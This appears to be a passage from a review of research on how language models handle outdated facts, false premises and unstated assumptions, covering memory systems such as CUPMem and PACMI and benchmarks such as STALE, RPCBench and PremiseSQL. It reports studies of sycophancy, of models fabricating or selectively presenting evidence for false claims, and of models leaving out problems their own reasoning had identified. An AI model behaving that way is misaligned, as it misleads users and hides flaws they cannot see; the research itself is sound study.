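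Even with correct dates, more than half of the right answers still turned wrong. One reason may be that the formula gives little weight to small differences in age. If a collection spans 30 years, a document that is three years newer gains only 0.5 × 3/30 = 0.05, which a small difference in wording can cancel. Giving recency more weight would cause other errors, because the newest document may repeat an old rule or, like the EU's lead directive, contain a limit that does not apply yet.

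Putting the right document first may also not be enough if the old one stays in the input. When Murshed sorted the two best matches by date, the current fact came first 93 percent of the time instead of 46. But the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B, answering from those results, fell from 56 to 33 percent. It received both versions without their dates and often answered from the wrong one. GLM-4.6 improved only from 61 to 68 percent. Showing the year of each statement raised both models to about 95 percent, and keeping only the latest version of each fact in the store did slightly better.

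Dates worked well there and badly in the experiment with 50 reversals because models can use dates to tell which version is newer only when both versions are in the input. The date on an old version doesn't show that a replacement exists, so a system that might not retrieve every version needs end dates.

### How a new fact can cancel an old memory

Assistants that remember their users can make the same mistake with notes from earlier conversations. Personal facts are harder to keep current, because people rarely mention when one stops being true. Suppose a user says that they enjoy cycling to work every day. Months later, they mention that they broke a leg playing basketball and ask how to recover. The second message does not mention cycling, so a program that looks for contradictory sentences will not connect the two. Anyone planning the user's commute should still connect them, because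 the user probably can't cycle with a broken leg.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines an implicit conflict as one in which a new message makes an earlier belief about the user false, given ordinary knowledge of the world, and no later message explicitly withdraws that belief. In the simpler type, the belief and the new message concern the same attribute, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other type, a change in one attribute affects another, as when a broken leg affects the user's commute.

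STALE contains 400 such scenarios, 200 of each type. Language models drafted them and researchers reviewed each one. Every conflict lies within a history of 50 conversations, about 150,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). Each scenario comes with three kinds of test:

- **State resolution** asks directly whether the old fact still holds: does the user still commute by bike?
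- **Premise resistance** takes the old fact for granted, for example by asking for a new scenic cycling route to work tomorrow.
- **Implicit policy adaptation** makes an ordinary request that depends on the new fact without mentioning it, such as how to get to a meeting at the office.

The table gives the percentage of answers that passed, first for conflicts within one attribute and then for those that spread to another. The last row shows CUPMem, a memory system that the same team built.

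| System | State resolution | Premise resistance | Implicit policy adaptation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| CUPMem with GPT-4o-mini | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, scored 55.2 percent, the highest of the tested models without a special memory system, though newer models may score higher. It often identified that a fact had changed but failed to act on the change. When asked directly, it identified 92 percent of the conflicts within one attribute, but it resisted the outdated premise in only 30 percent of the same scenarios.

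One objection to the premise test is that a user who asks for a cycling route may have recovered, and the request itself is some evidence of this. The researchers tried to limit this problem by checking that each question came while the new fact should still apply. The judge model also passed any answer that acknowledged the new situation, so an assistant could suggest a route, ask about the leg and still pass. The very low scores therefore mean that most models did not mention the change.

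Missing information explains only part of the failure. In Chao and colleagues' premise test, LightMem, the strongest existing memory system they tested, retrieved the new fact in 77.5 percent of cases but still answered incorrectly in 99 percent of those. When the new facts first arrived, LightMem had often found the matching old notes, but it classified only 3.3 percent of them as needing an update. Both the old and new notes therefore stayed in memory, and the wording of the question favored the old one.

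### Revising memories when a new fact arrives

The alternative is to resolve the conflict when the new fact comes in, before anyone asks a question. ERASE, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge*, does this for a store of short factual statements. When a new document arrives, ERASE searches the store for similar statements. A language model then decides whether the document supports each statement, makes it false or doesn't affect it. The model rewrites false statements where it can, and the system adds new facts from the document. For example, after receiving an article about the death of Queen Elizabeth II, ERASE would replace her with King Charles III as Scotland's head of state.

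On news questions and simple changes in conversations, ERASE raised accuracy over ordinary retrieval by 7 to 13 points with Mixtral-8x7B and 6 to 10 points with Llama 3 8B, both old models. It did not help with indirect changes, such as when Bob changes jobs and Jane may therefore no longer be his coworker. On questions about facts that had changed once in this way, Mixtral scored 20 percent with ERASE and 21 percent without it. The search for similar statements often missed the ones that needed editing. For the same reason, a search for statements similar to a message about a broken leg would probably miss a note about cycling.

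Editing can also destroy good information. In a version of ERASE that Murshed rebuilt, GLM-4.6 made most edits correctly, and answers drawn from the store were 98 percent accurate. When the smaller Qwen2.5 14B made the edits, the system deleted facts about people the new statement had not mentioned. For 13 percent of the facts tested, the search then returned neither the old version nor the new one.

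**CUPMem** searches more widely for notes that a change might affect. For the cyclist with the broken leg, it works as follows:

1. It extracts from the new conversation whatever bears on the user's present situation and files it in a fixed scheme of ten areas. The injury goes under health and mobility.
2. It compares the injury with existing notes on the same subject, and adds, refines or replaces a note as needed.
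3. A language model predicts which other areas the change could affect. Here it should name routine and transport, which contains the cycling note. A limited search of the rest of the store provides a second chance to find affected notes.
4. A language model decides whether each note it has found still holds. The system archives the cycling note as stale instead of deleting it. Since the user has not said how they now travel, it marks their current way of commuting as unknown.
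5. When a question arrives, the system works out what the question takes for granted and checks this against the marks. A request for a cycling route now rests on a stale note, so the system blocks that premise and answers from the notes that are still active.

CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score on STALE from 8.7 to 68.0 percent, with the largest gains in premise resistance. On ordinary requests, it passed only 32 and 43 percent of the tests, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro without any memory system. The underlying model may partly explain these low scores. *TRACE* (2026) reports that CUPMem with a Qwen model passed 75 percent of the ordinary requests and 81 percent of the tests overall on a small set of conflicts that spread between attributes. The same team designed STALE and CUPMem, although it fixed the ten areas before testing and without using the test scenarios. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware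 Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) describes CUPMem as a prototype for STALE's setting, not a general-purpose memory system.

**PACMI**, from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), instead records which memories depend on which. Suppose an assistant has stored a note that a hotel has rooms on 10 January, a claim based on that note, and a booking plan that uses the claim. Links connect the note to the claim and the claim to the plan. The assistant then learns that the hotel is sold out:

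1. A language model compares the news with the stored memories and finds that it updates the note about rooms. PACMI marks that note "superseded".
2. PACMI follows the links. The claim that the note supported becomes "needs verification", and the plan that used the claim becomes "historical only". Everything else stays "active", even a similar note about another hotel.
3. When a question about the present arrives, PACMI adjusts each memory's similarity score according to its state. It adds 0.12 for active memories and 0.04 for those that need verification, and subtracts 0.10 for historical and 0.22 for superseded ones. A question about the past reverses the preference.
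4. A premise checker compares the question with the superseded and current facts. If the question assumes that the hotel has rooms, the checker puts both the old fact and the new one into the prompt for the answer.

The team tested PACMI on 100 invented cases with three questions each: one about the present, one about the past, and one that assumed the outdated fact. PACMI answered 99 percent correctly, against 90 percent for the strongest alternative. Most of the gain came from the premise checker. Removing it raised errors on the questions with an outdated premise from 3 to 50 out of 100. Removing the step that follows the links raised errors on all 300 questions only from 3 to 11, which could be chance (p = 0.057). Each case had just six old memories, and the model usually saw five entries, nearly always including the new fact, so it could often work out the consequences without that step.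 The links might matter more in a store with thousands of notes.

The test also showed why a system should keep old memories. PACMI correctly answered all of the questions about the past, while a simpler method that overwrote old memories answered 42 percent correctly because the earlier facts were gone.

The premise checker flagged all 100 questions with an outdated premise and raised no false alarms on the other 200, but the conditions were unusually favorable. The researchers supplied the links between old memories, which a real assistant would have to infer from conversations. PACMI had already sorted the facts into outdated and current before the checker saw a question. The questions also followed templates, so those with a false premise contained the outdated value directly and those about the past were explicitly marked as such. Even for questions of this kind, 100 successes in 100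 attempts are compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3 percent.

The cases also could not show whether PACMI discards too much. Every memory linked to an outdated fact was meant to lose its active status, so following a link was always right. In real use, a user who moves to another city may keep the same job and work remotely. If PACMI had linked the job to the old address, it would cast doubt on a fact that is still true.

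## Why models accept the premises in a request

Sometimes the request itself contains the outdated or unchecked premise, as when a plant manager assumes that a blood lead level of 15 is under the limit. People usually accept such premises in ordinary conversation, often with good reason, and training gives models a similar tendency.

### Presupposition and accommodation

The philosopher David Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, compared a conversation to a baseball game. A conversation's score includes whatever the speakers take for granted. When a remark presupposes something that is not yet part of the score, listeners normally add it immediately, provided that nobody objects. Lewis called this accommodation. For example, "All Fred's children are asleep" presupposes that Fred has children, so listeners normally assume he does, even if nobody has mentioned them before.

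Baseball has no such rule. A batter who walks to first base after three balls, when the rules require four, has made a mistake, and the count stays at three. In conversation, acting as if P were in the score usually puts it there. But accommodation changes only what the speakers take for granted, not facts such as whether Fred has children or what a legal limit is.

Accepting the premises in a request saves time, and most presuppositions are true. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found a false one in only about 13 of 100 real questions to chatbots, and methods that rejected more false presuppositions tended to reject more true ones too. But a false premise that goes unchallenged can become a shared assumption in the conversation. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), a study of loaded political questions,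 argues for this reason that models should not accept false presuppositions without comment.

A model's silence is also weaker evidence that a premise is true than a person's silence. If a friend who knows Fred well doesn't object to the remark about his children, that is some evidence that he has children, because the friend would probably have corrected a mistake. The model's silence about the limit gives the manager similar evidence only if the model usually objects to false premises.

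### How training adds to the habit

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, even when they are wrong. A common explanation is preference training. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people slightly favor answers that agree with them, this process can strengthen the bias, as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out formally. There is some evidence for such a bias. In an earlier analysis of Anthropic's preference data, recounted in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

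But most of the habit may begin before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of their training. One of their three benchmarks, ELEPHANT, partly measures whether a model accepts the user's premise or challenges it. OLMo 3 7B scored 53 percent on it after initial training on general text, 84 percent after instruction tuning (training on example requests with good answers) and 88 percent after preference training. The other two models' scores rose by 27 and 35 points during instruction tuning and fell slightly during preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 4.2 points.

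The ELEPHANT score also counts other habits, such as emotional validation, so it does not measure acceptance of premises alone. Still, the timing makes sense if most example answers in instruction tuning simply carry out the request, because a model is then trained on few cases in which the best answer begins by questioning the request.

### RPCBench: faulty requests for recommendations

RPCBench, a set of test requests from Chen and colleagues, measures how often models object to a faulty premise when nobody has told them to look for one. It contains 4,623 requests for films, news articles, local businesses, sports products and books. GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a request that the supplied data could answer, then added one faulty premise. The other model reviewed the result, and people removed duplicates. Each tested model receives the faulty request along with data about the user's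 history and the available items.

The failures fall into four groups. The last column gives the average percentage that 11 models detected.

| Group | Requests | Example | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | 1,300 | The user asks which of two weight benches will hold them and their plates, but gives no weights. | 10.0 |
| Inconsistent | 1,867 | The user wants an alternative to a restaurant because it closes on Sundays, but the data lists Sunday hours. | 62.9 |
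| Unsupported | 1,020 | The user wants a sports article that takes under three minutes to read, but the data has no reading times. | 76.8 |
| Boundary | 436 | The user tells the assistant to put a bike light in their shopping cart and schedule delivery, which it cannot do. | 67.2 |

The boundary group also includes unsafe or illegal goals, such as a request for a book with ideas for vivisecting animals.

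Three judge models gave each answer separate scores for whether the answering model detected a problem with the request, located its cause, and handled it well, for example by asking for the missing weight, giving a conditional answer or refusing. The scores for locating and handling cover only the problems that the answering model detected.

On average, the models detected 51.5 percent of the failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate, at 60.0 percent. Two Llama 3.1 models from 2024 lowered the average, detecting 19 and 23 percent, while the other nine models detected between 54 and 60 percent. Once a model had detected a failure, it scored an average of 0.84 for locating it and 0.79 for handling it, where 1 is perfect.

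Chen and colleagues combine the three scores as

overall score = D × 2LH / (L + H),

where D is the detection rate, L the locating score and H the handling score. The second factor is the harmonic mean of L and H, which is low if either of them is low. GPT-5.5 had D = 0.596, L = 0.917 and H = 0.826, for an overall score of 0.518. Perfect locating and handling would raise this only to 0.596. Perfect detection, with locating and handling unchanged, would raise it to 0.869. Detection is therefore the bottleneck, because a model cannot ask about or correct a problem that it has not detected.

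The second calculation is probably too optimistic, because the failures that GPT-5.5 missed may also be harder to locate and handle. The handling scores are also less reliable than the others. In a check of 500 answers, human raters agreed with the judge models on 95 percent of the detection scores but only 71 percent of the handling scores. For unsupported premises, agreement on handling was 42 percent.

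Avoiding false alarms does not explain the low detection rate. Chen and colleagues gave the models 400 sound requests paired with faulty versions. The models wrongly objected to sound requests in 24 of 4,400 cases, or 0.55 percent, and missed about half of the faulty ones. With a false-alarm rate this low, they have room to object much more often.

Models sometimes identify a failure without mentioning it in their answer. Seven of the models supplied their reasoning, the text written before the final answer. In 27 percent of the cases where the reasoning identified the faulty premise, the answer did not mention it. The study's counts imply that the reasoning identified about 79 percent of all failures, while the answers mentioned about 58 percent. For underspecified requests, the figures were about 41 and 11 percent. These gaps could be somewhat too large, because a judge may count a passing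 remark in the reasoning as a detection. But much of the problem seems to be that models leave out failures they have identified, and a user who sees only the answer cannot tell when this has happened.

Irrelevant data made the problem worse. When the researchers removed fields unrelated to the planted failure from 400 requests, the average overall score rose from 0.53 to 0.67. A real system could not trim its data as precisely, because it would not know where the failure was.

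RPCBench does not show how often real users make such mistakes, because language models wrote the requests and every one contains a failure. Its weakest result may also partly reflect a strict standard. One of the two weight benches has a documented limit of 600 pounds and the other has no listed limit, so many shop assistants would recommend the first without asking what the customer weighs.

### Newer models and other kinds of request

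The problem persists in later models. *PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, on 1,800 faulty questions about databases. One question refers to "person with id 5" when the database has no table of persons, and a model may silently assume that the user means an actor. Without a warning, the models detected 32 percent of the faults on average. Claude Opus 5.5 did best with 49 percent, and GPT-6.1-Sol detected 42 percent.

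When the prompt warned that the question might contain errors, the rate for Claude Opus 5.5 rose to 67 percent, and it correctly judged 87 percent of the original, sound questions to be valid. Another prompt told the models that the question did contain a flaw. For the sound questions, this was a false premise, and the models often accepted it. Claude Opus 5.5 judged only 58 percent of them valid, and the figure for GPT-6.1-Sol fell from 91 to 32 percent. A developer who wants a model to check premises should therefore avoid telling it what it will find.

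Detection depends heavily on the kind of fault. Arena, a platform for comparing AI models, reports results for BullshitBench v2, a set of 100 questions that use real technical terms but make no sense. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91 percent of them, the best result among 88 model configurations from early 2026. The same model detected 58 percent of the failures in RPCBench and 26 percent of those in PremiseSQL without a warning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three judges for BullshitBench, which may have raised its score slightly. A more important reason for the gap is probably that a meaningless question is easier to recognize than a sensible one with a single wrong detail. Stale premises nearly always appear in sensible questions.

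### Premises a model can calculate with

Models accept some unsupported premises more readily than others. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added invented facts to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Jones has 14 items, and no price is given. When the question added that Jones was born in Ohio and asked for the total in dollars, the model replied that it lacked the financial information to determine it. When the question instead added that Jones sells each item for $3, the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42. The original problem supports neither addition, and the only difference between them is that the model can use the price to calculate a total.

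The main experiment tested four models, with 2 to 26 billion parameters, on 150 problems per condition. In half of the conditions, the invented fact was about a person in the problem, and in the other half it was about someone else. A response counted as flagging if it said the information given was not enough to answer the question, and as committing if it gave an answer anyway. Some responses did both. The table shows the percentages for facts about a person in the problem, first for irrelevant facts and then for usable ones.

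| Model | Flagged | Committed to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85 → 55 | 37 → 55 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67 → 47 | 47 → 75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89 → 74 | 19 → 40 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 91 → 79 | 23 → 49 |

Across all the conditions, a usable fact lowered flagging by 8 to 30 percentage points and raised commitment by 9 to 37, and every difference was statistically significant. But even when a usable fact was present, three of the four models still flagged most questions, so the $42 answer is the clearest example of the effect rather than a typical response.

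RPCBench shows a similar pattern with larger models. They detected most requests that depended on data they didn't have, such as reading times, but rarely objected to underspecified requests, where they could pick a plausible option and continue.

Madiraju also compared questions that ask about a missing fact with questions that assert it. On the arithmetic problems, flagging fell by 11 to 38 points when the question asserted the fact. On questions about short encyclopedia passages, it fell by 42 points for Gemma-4-E2B, but the two Qwen models flagged at least 94 percent of the questions in both versions. The Qwen results count against a general effect of assertion. Madiraju treats them as uninformative because the scores were near the maximum, but scores that high had plenty of room to fall.

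In the next test, Gemma-4-E2B received a partly completed calculation in which Madiraju had either deleted one intermediate value or replaced it with a wrong one. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model still reached the correct answer.

| Position of the value | Deleted | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 42 | 19 |
| Middle | 78 | 23 |
| Late | 98 | 35 |

The model flagged the wrong value only 34 percent of the time, even though it could have recalculated the value from the problem. A model can continue with a wrong number without working out the right one, which it would have to do if the number were missing. The same could happen in a long recommendation if an early step uses last year's price.

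Judge models did not show the same weakness when they read worked solutions and decided whether the answer followed. They passed 78 to 99 percent of the solutions from which Madiraju had deleted a required step. This can be defensible, since a reader can often infer the missing step. Solutions with an invented fact are a better test of premise checking. The largest judge rejected 29 percent of these, compared with 5 percent of those with a deleted step and 2 percent of intact ones. It was therefore better at spotting invented facts than missing steps, the reverse of what Madiraju had predicted, though it still missed most of the invented facts. The smaller judges' results are hard to interpret, partly because one of them answered "valid" for almost everything.

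Madiraju found that Gemma-4-E2B did worse when told to label each question "answer", "ask" or "reject" before responding. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61 to 39 percent, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30 to 5 percent. The test used only one prompt on one small model, and the warning in PremiseSQL worked much better with larger models.

Madiraju concedes that answering $42 may not be a mistake. Nobody told the models to reject facts that appeared only in the question, and someone who writes "given that Jones sells each of them for $3" may want the total on that assumption. Accepting a premise that the asker has stated is ordinary cooperation, a point for which Madiraju cites Lewis. The experiment therefore shows that models check less when they have something to calculate with, but not that they fail when asked to check. Testing that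 would require an explicit instruction to use only the source.

The conditional reading does not justify every response. On the encyclopedia passages, models sometimes wrote that the passage stated the invented figure, which is false however the question is read. The conditional reading is also a weaker defense when the figure comes from a search result or another program, because its appearance there doesn't show that the user wants to assume it. Even when the figure does come from the user, the model can answer the question and remind the user that the price is an assumption by writing "If each item sells for $3, the total is $42."

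All four models were small by the standards of 2026. The gap in flagging fell from 30 points in the smaller Gemma model to 12 in the larger one, and from 20 in the smaller Qwen model to 15 in the larger one, so the largest current models may show a smaller gap or none.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested whether step-by-step reasoning leads models to examine the premises of a question. They used about 13,000 true, false and mixed claims about health, science and general knowledge, and turned each into queries at five levels of presupposition, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence that the claim is true. Six models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered the queries both with reasoning off or at its minimum and with more reasoning.

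Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points. On false claims alone, the gain ranged from about 2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 13 for GPT-OSS 20B. But models with reasoning still failed to challenge 26 to 42 percent of the false presuppositions, and 37 to 70 percent of those at the strongest level. These failures include both neutral answers and agreement. Prompts at the strongest level also tell the model to argue for the false premise, so some failures at that level may come from following the instruction rather than accepting the premise.

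Reasoning also led the models to give fewer neutral answers, so more of their errors came from taking the wrong side. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim. In 57 percent of them, the reasoning expressed uncertainty, and in most of those the model then introduced a small factual error and built on it. In 43 percent of the responses, the model presented evidence selectively or misrepresented it. About 12 percent contained outright fabrication, almost always when the user had demanded an article.

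RPCBench compares long and short reasoning by the same model. The detection rate rose from 56 percent for the shortest tenth of each model's reasoning texts to 63 percent for the seventh tenth, then fell to 39 percent for the longest tenth. Models detected, exactly located and fully handled 47 percent of failures in the shortest tenth and 18 percent in the longest.

Long reasoning may not cause bad answers, because a difficult request may produce both. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for the model, the type of failure and the length of the input, detection no longer fell for the longest reasoning texts, but fully correct handling still did. The output limit may explain part of that drop. Responses could contain at most 6,000 tokens, and the longest tenth of the reasoning texts had a median of 4,855, so some models may have had little room left for an answer.

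On BullshitBench, more reasoning did not reliably help, and in several model families it lowered the rate of clear rejections. Arena suggests that developers train reasoning models to solve whatever problem they receive, so the models spend the extra reasoning on the answer and do not examine the question more closely. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (Kolter, Risteski and Raghunathan, 2026) reports a related pattern, in which models often commit to an answer early and use the remaining text to justify it. This habit strongly predicts flawed reasoning, and accuracy in arithmetic, mathematics and science improved when small models were trained to build confidence gradually. A model that accepts the user's premise from the start would plausibly use further reasoning to defend it, though the paper's main experiments did not concern presuppositions.

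These results support turning reasoning on for factual questions, where it helped modestly, but not relying on it to expose a false premise. None of the comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026.

### Confident answers from a model on a phone

Small models that run on phones and laptops often have no second system to catch a false premise they have accepted. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited the roughly 3-billion-parameter model that Apple lets developers build into their apps. They asked it 110 questions with a false premise, such as one about a property of something that does not exist. It confidently answered 69 percent of them and challenged the premise or declined to answer the rest.

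Three other models of similar size gave confident answers to only 7 to 26 percent of the same questions, so small size alone does not explain the result. The comparison is imperfect because those models ran on servers and used different settings. Apple's model was not generally cautious either, since it refused fewer than 1 percent of 150 comparable questions that did have an answer.

The model's stated confidence did not help separate right answers from wrong ones, because it averaged about 99 out of 100 for both. Pandey and colleagues then trained a program to tell them apart using 15 features that a user could see, such as length, hedging and stated confidence. Given one right and one wrong answer, the program would rank them correctly about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Most of these answers were to ordinary factual questions, but 108 were to the questions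 with a false premise.

Asking the model several times worked better. When the system drew five answers to each question and withheld the result if they disagreed, confident answers to false premises fell from 75 to 3 percent on a set of 76 questions. On ordinary factual questions, accuracy rose from 43 to 83 percent, but the system answered only 28 percent of them.

The method works because an invented detail tends to change from one attempt to the next, but an outdated fact may stay the same. If a model has learned an old legal limit from thousands of pages, all five answers may repeat it, and their agreement would make the stale figure look more reliable than it is.

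## Assumptions a model makes without stating them

The question about a blood lead level of 15 did not mention a country, and the model applied US workplace standards. Few requests include everything a recommendation depends on, so models routinely rely on such defaults, which become unstated assumptions when the model leaves them out of its answer.

| Gap in the request | Possible default | Someone for whom the advice could be wrong |
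|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | US federal law applies | A factory manager in Ireland |
| Budget | The user can pay for a year in advance | A student who can only pay monthly |
| Software version | The server runs the version the model has seen most often | A company whose server runs an older one |
| Patient group | The patient is an adult with healthy kidneys | A patient with kidney disease |
| Cause and effect | Sales rose because of the new website | A shop owner whose competitor closed that month |

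Many of a model's default assumptions probably come from the most common case in its training data. Models also rarely point out the missing information, as the RPCBench results showed.

An unstated assumption is harder to catch than a false statement because there is no sentence to look up. A summary of US lead rules can be accurate in every line and still mislead a manager in Ireland, who has to think to ask whether the rules apply there. Once someone writes the assumption down, a program can check it if it concerns the outside world. If it concerns the user's budget or kidney function, the user may be the only one who can confirm it.

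### A risk score that depends on what the records leave out

Technical advice can rest on assumptions that a client would never think to ask about. Zhang and Coston (2026) studied one such case in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* A child-welfare hotline worker deciding whether to investigate a report wants to know how likely a second report is within six months if nobody investigates the first. Past records do not show this directly, because the agency investigated some of the cases and offered services that may have prevented a second report. A program trained on all the records can rate children who were helped this way as low-risk, and workers may then decide not to investigate similar cases where an investigation would help.

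One remedy is to train the program only on children whom nobody investigated. Let X be a child's recorded features, and let T be 1 if the agency investigated and 0 if it did not. Y is whether a second report followed, and Y(0) is whether one would have followed without an investigation. The remedy relies on two equalities:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0].

The left side is the risk the worker wants to know, and the right side is what the program learns. The second equality holds because, for children who were not investigated, the recorded outcome is the outcome without an investigation. The first equality requires conditional ignorability, the assumption that among children with the same recorded features, the decision to investigate was unrelated to how they would have fared without an investigation. In practice, the records must contain everything that both influenced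 the workers' decisions and relates to the child's risk.

Suppose 100 children have identical records, but hotline workers heard something alarming about 40 of them and did not write it down. Without an investigation, a second report would follow for 30 of these 40 children and for 6 of the other 60, so the average risk is 36 percent. The workers investigate the 40, and a second report follows for only 8 of them. A program trained on the other 60 estimates a risk of 6/60, or 10 percent, and assigns it to all 100 children. Training on all 100 would give (8 + 6)/100, or 14 percent, so the remedy underestimates the risk by more than the method it replaces. If the advice had stated the assumption, the analyst would have had a reason to ask the hotline workers what they act on but do not record.

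Zhang and Coston gave this task, and similar ones about healthcare and job training, to 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. One version of the prompt told the models to train only on untreated cases, meaning people who had not received the intervention. Among the answers that did so, few named even one assumption that the method needs:

- Six models tested in August 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, named one in 13 of 534 answers, or 2.4 percent.
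- Five newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, named one in 95 of 450 answers, or 21.1 percent.

The models behind the second average differed widely. On the child-welfare task, Claude Opus 5.5 named an assumption in 29 of 30 answers, while the other four new models did so in 25 of 120.

The prompt supplied the method and a reason for using it, so the models may have treated the choice as already justified. A model that chose the method itself might explain more. The omission still matters, because a user who requests a method may not know what it assumes.

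When the prompt gave no guidance on method, the models seldom chose a suitable one. The older models never did so for child welfare or healthcare, and the newer ones did so in 23 percent of child welfare answers and 2 percent of healthcare answers. They did much better on job training, at 20 percent for the older models and 78 percent for the newer ones, possibly because the data for that task is well known in research on this problem. When the prompt described in ordinary language how the intervention affects outcomes and how people would use the predictions, the newer models chose a suitable method in 448 of 450 answers. A user can therefore prevent some bad assumptions by explaining what the advice is for, even without knowing the statistics.

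In 86 of 150 child-welfare answers written without guidance, the newer models explained how past investigations distort the records but wrote code that did not correct for the distortion. In 63 of the 86, they warned that the code did not estimate the risk a child would face without an investigation. A careful reader could act on that warning, but the code would still produce a score for every child. These counts come from a judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, which agreed with human raters more closely about the code than about some features of the explanations.

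### Advice that treats a correlation as a cause

A recommendation to change something usually assumes that the change will cause the desired result. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested whether models question this assumption when they advise managers. Each of its six scenarios about companies and AI included a correlation that could have another explanation. In one, report-writing time fell by 40 percent after a firm adopted AI, but other improvements to the workflow could account for the gain. A company that bought the same software without making those improvements might save much less time.

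Each scenario came in two versions. One asked the model to examine the data academically "from the perspective of causal relationships", and the other asked for advice that a manager could present at a meeting. A judge model scored each answer 0 if it treated the correlation as a cause, 1 if it gave only a vague reservation, such as "please consider carefully", 2 if it named a specific alternative explanation, and 3 if it explained what evidence would settle the matter, such as a randomized comparison. Okumura counted scores of 2 and 3 as causal caution.

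The table gives the percentage of answers that showed causal caution. For the last column, Okumura ran the advice prompts again and, after each answer, asked the model in one sentence to reconsider its judgment from a causal perspective.

| Model | Academic question | Request for advice | Advice after the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 17 | 93 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100 | 18 | 98 |
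| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 17 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 7 | 73 |

The gap between the first two columns exaggerates the effect of an advisory setting, because the academic prompt explicitly requested the causal scrutiny being scored. The scores for advice are low even without that comparison, although a limit of about 1,000 tokens on most answers may have cut off some late caveats. The last column shows that the models could usually name another explanation when asked, though they had mostly left it out of their first answers.

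Nearly all the cautious advice came from one scenario, in which the question was how the company should judge whether to adopt AI. There, 34 of 40 answers showed causal caution, compared with only 1 of 200 in the other five scenarios, where the requests were for things like a way to explain the plan effectively. Okumura noticed this pattern after seeing the results, and with only one such scenario, we can't tell whether the question's wording or its subject made the difference. Still, there is little downside to a manager asking "How should we judge whether this worked?" before asking for a presentation.

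All the prompts were in Japanese and about adopting AI, so the rates may differ in other languages and fields. The four models are also older than the best models in the hotline study. Those newer models nearly always dealt with cause and effect once the prompt described the situation, so newer models may do better on Okumura's scenarios too.

### AssumptionMiner: listing the choices behind a program

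A reminder about causes works only if the user already suspects a causal mistake. A more general approach is to have a model list the choices it made. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) presents a system that does this for code. Wu counts a choice as an implicit assumption if the request does not state it, the code follows it, and a different choice would also satisfy the request but change what the program does.

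Wu sorts these assumptions into six categories. Most of the examples below come from a request for a login system that checks a user's credentials and returns a session token, a code that keeps the user logged in.

| Category | Share of tasks (%) | Example of an unstated choice |
|---|---|---|
| Input validation | 86 | Nobody will give the program an empty list |
| Data format | 75 | The session token is a plain identifier with no expiry date |
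| Error policy | 81 | After three failed attempts, the program raises a bare error |
| Persistence | 4 | The program keeps sessions only in memory |
| Performance | 76 | The program searches its records one by one |
| Security | 3 | The program protects passwords with MD5, a broken method |

The system works as follows:

1. A language model receives the request and the finished code. It lists each decision that the request did not require and names a realistic alternative.
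2. The model turns each decision into a record with a category, a description, the alternatives, and ratings of confidence and severity.
3. A program links each record to the lines of code it governs, mainly by matching words in the record with names in the code.
4. The developer confirms or changes each assumption. After a change, a model rewrites only the linked lines, with five lines on either side for context.

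In an early test on 30 tasks, this structured prompt found assumptions better than a plain request to list them, with scores of 0.59 and 0.41. The score, called F1, combines two shares:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of listed assumptions that match a reference list and R is the share of the reference list that the system found. Asking the model what questions it would have put to the user before coding scored only 0.37, because it produced questions about what might matter instead of the decisions the code contained.

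The full benchmark has 180 tasks and 676 assumptions, an average of 3.8 per task. GPT-4o wrote the reference lists of assumptions, and two developers checked the lists for only 30 tasks. Every task has between two and five assumptions, a narrow range that may partly reflect how many GPT-4o tends to list. The average is therefore best read as the number of assumptions GPT-4o identified per task.

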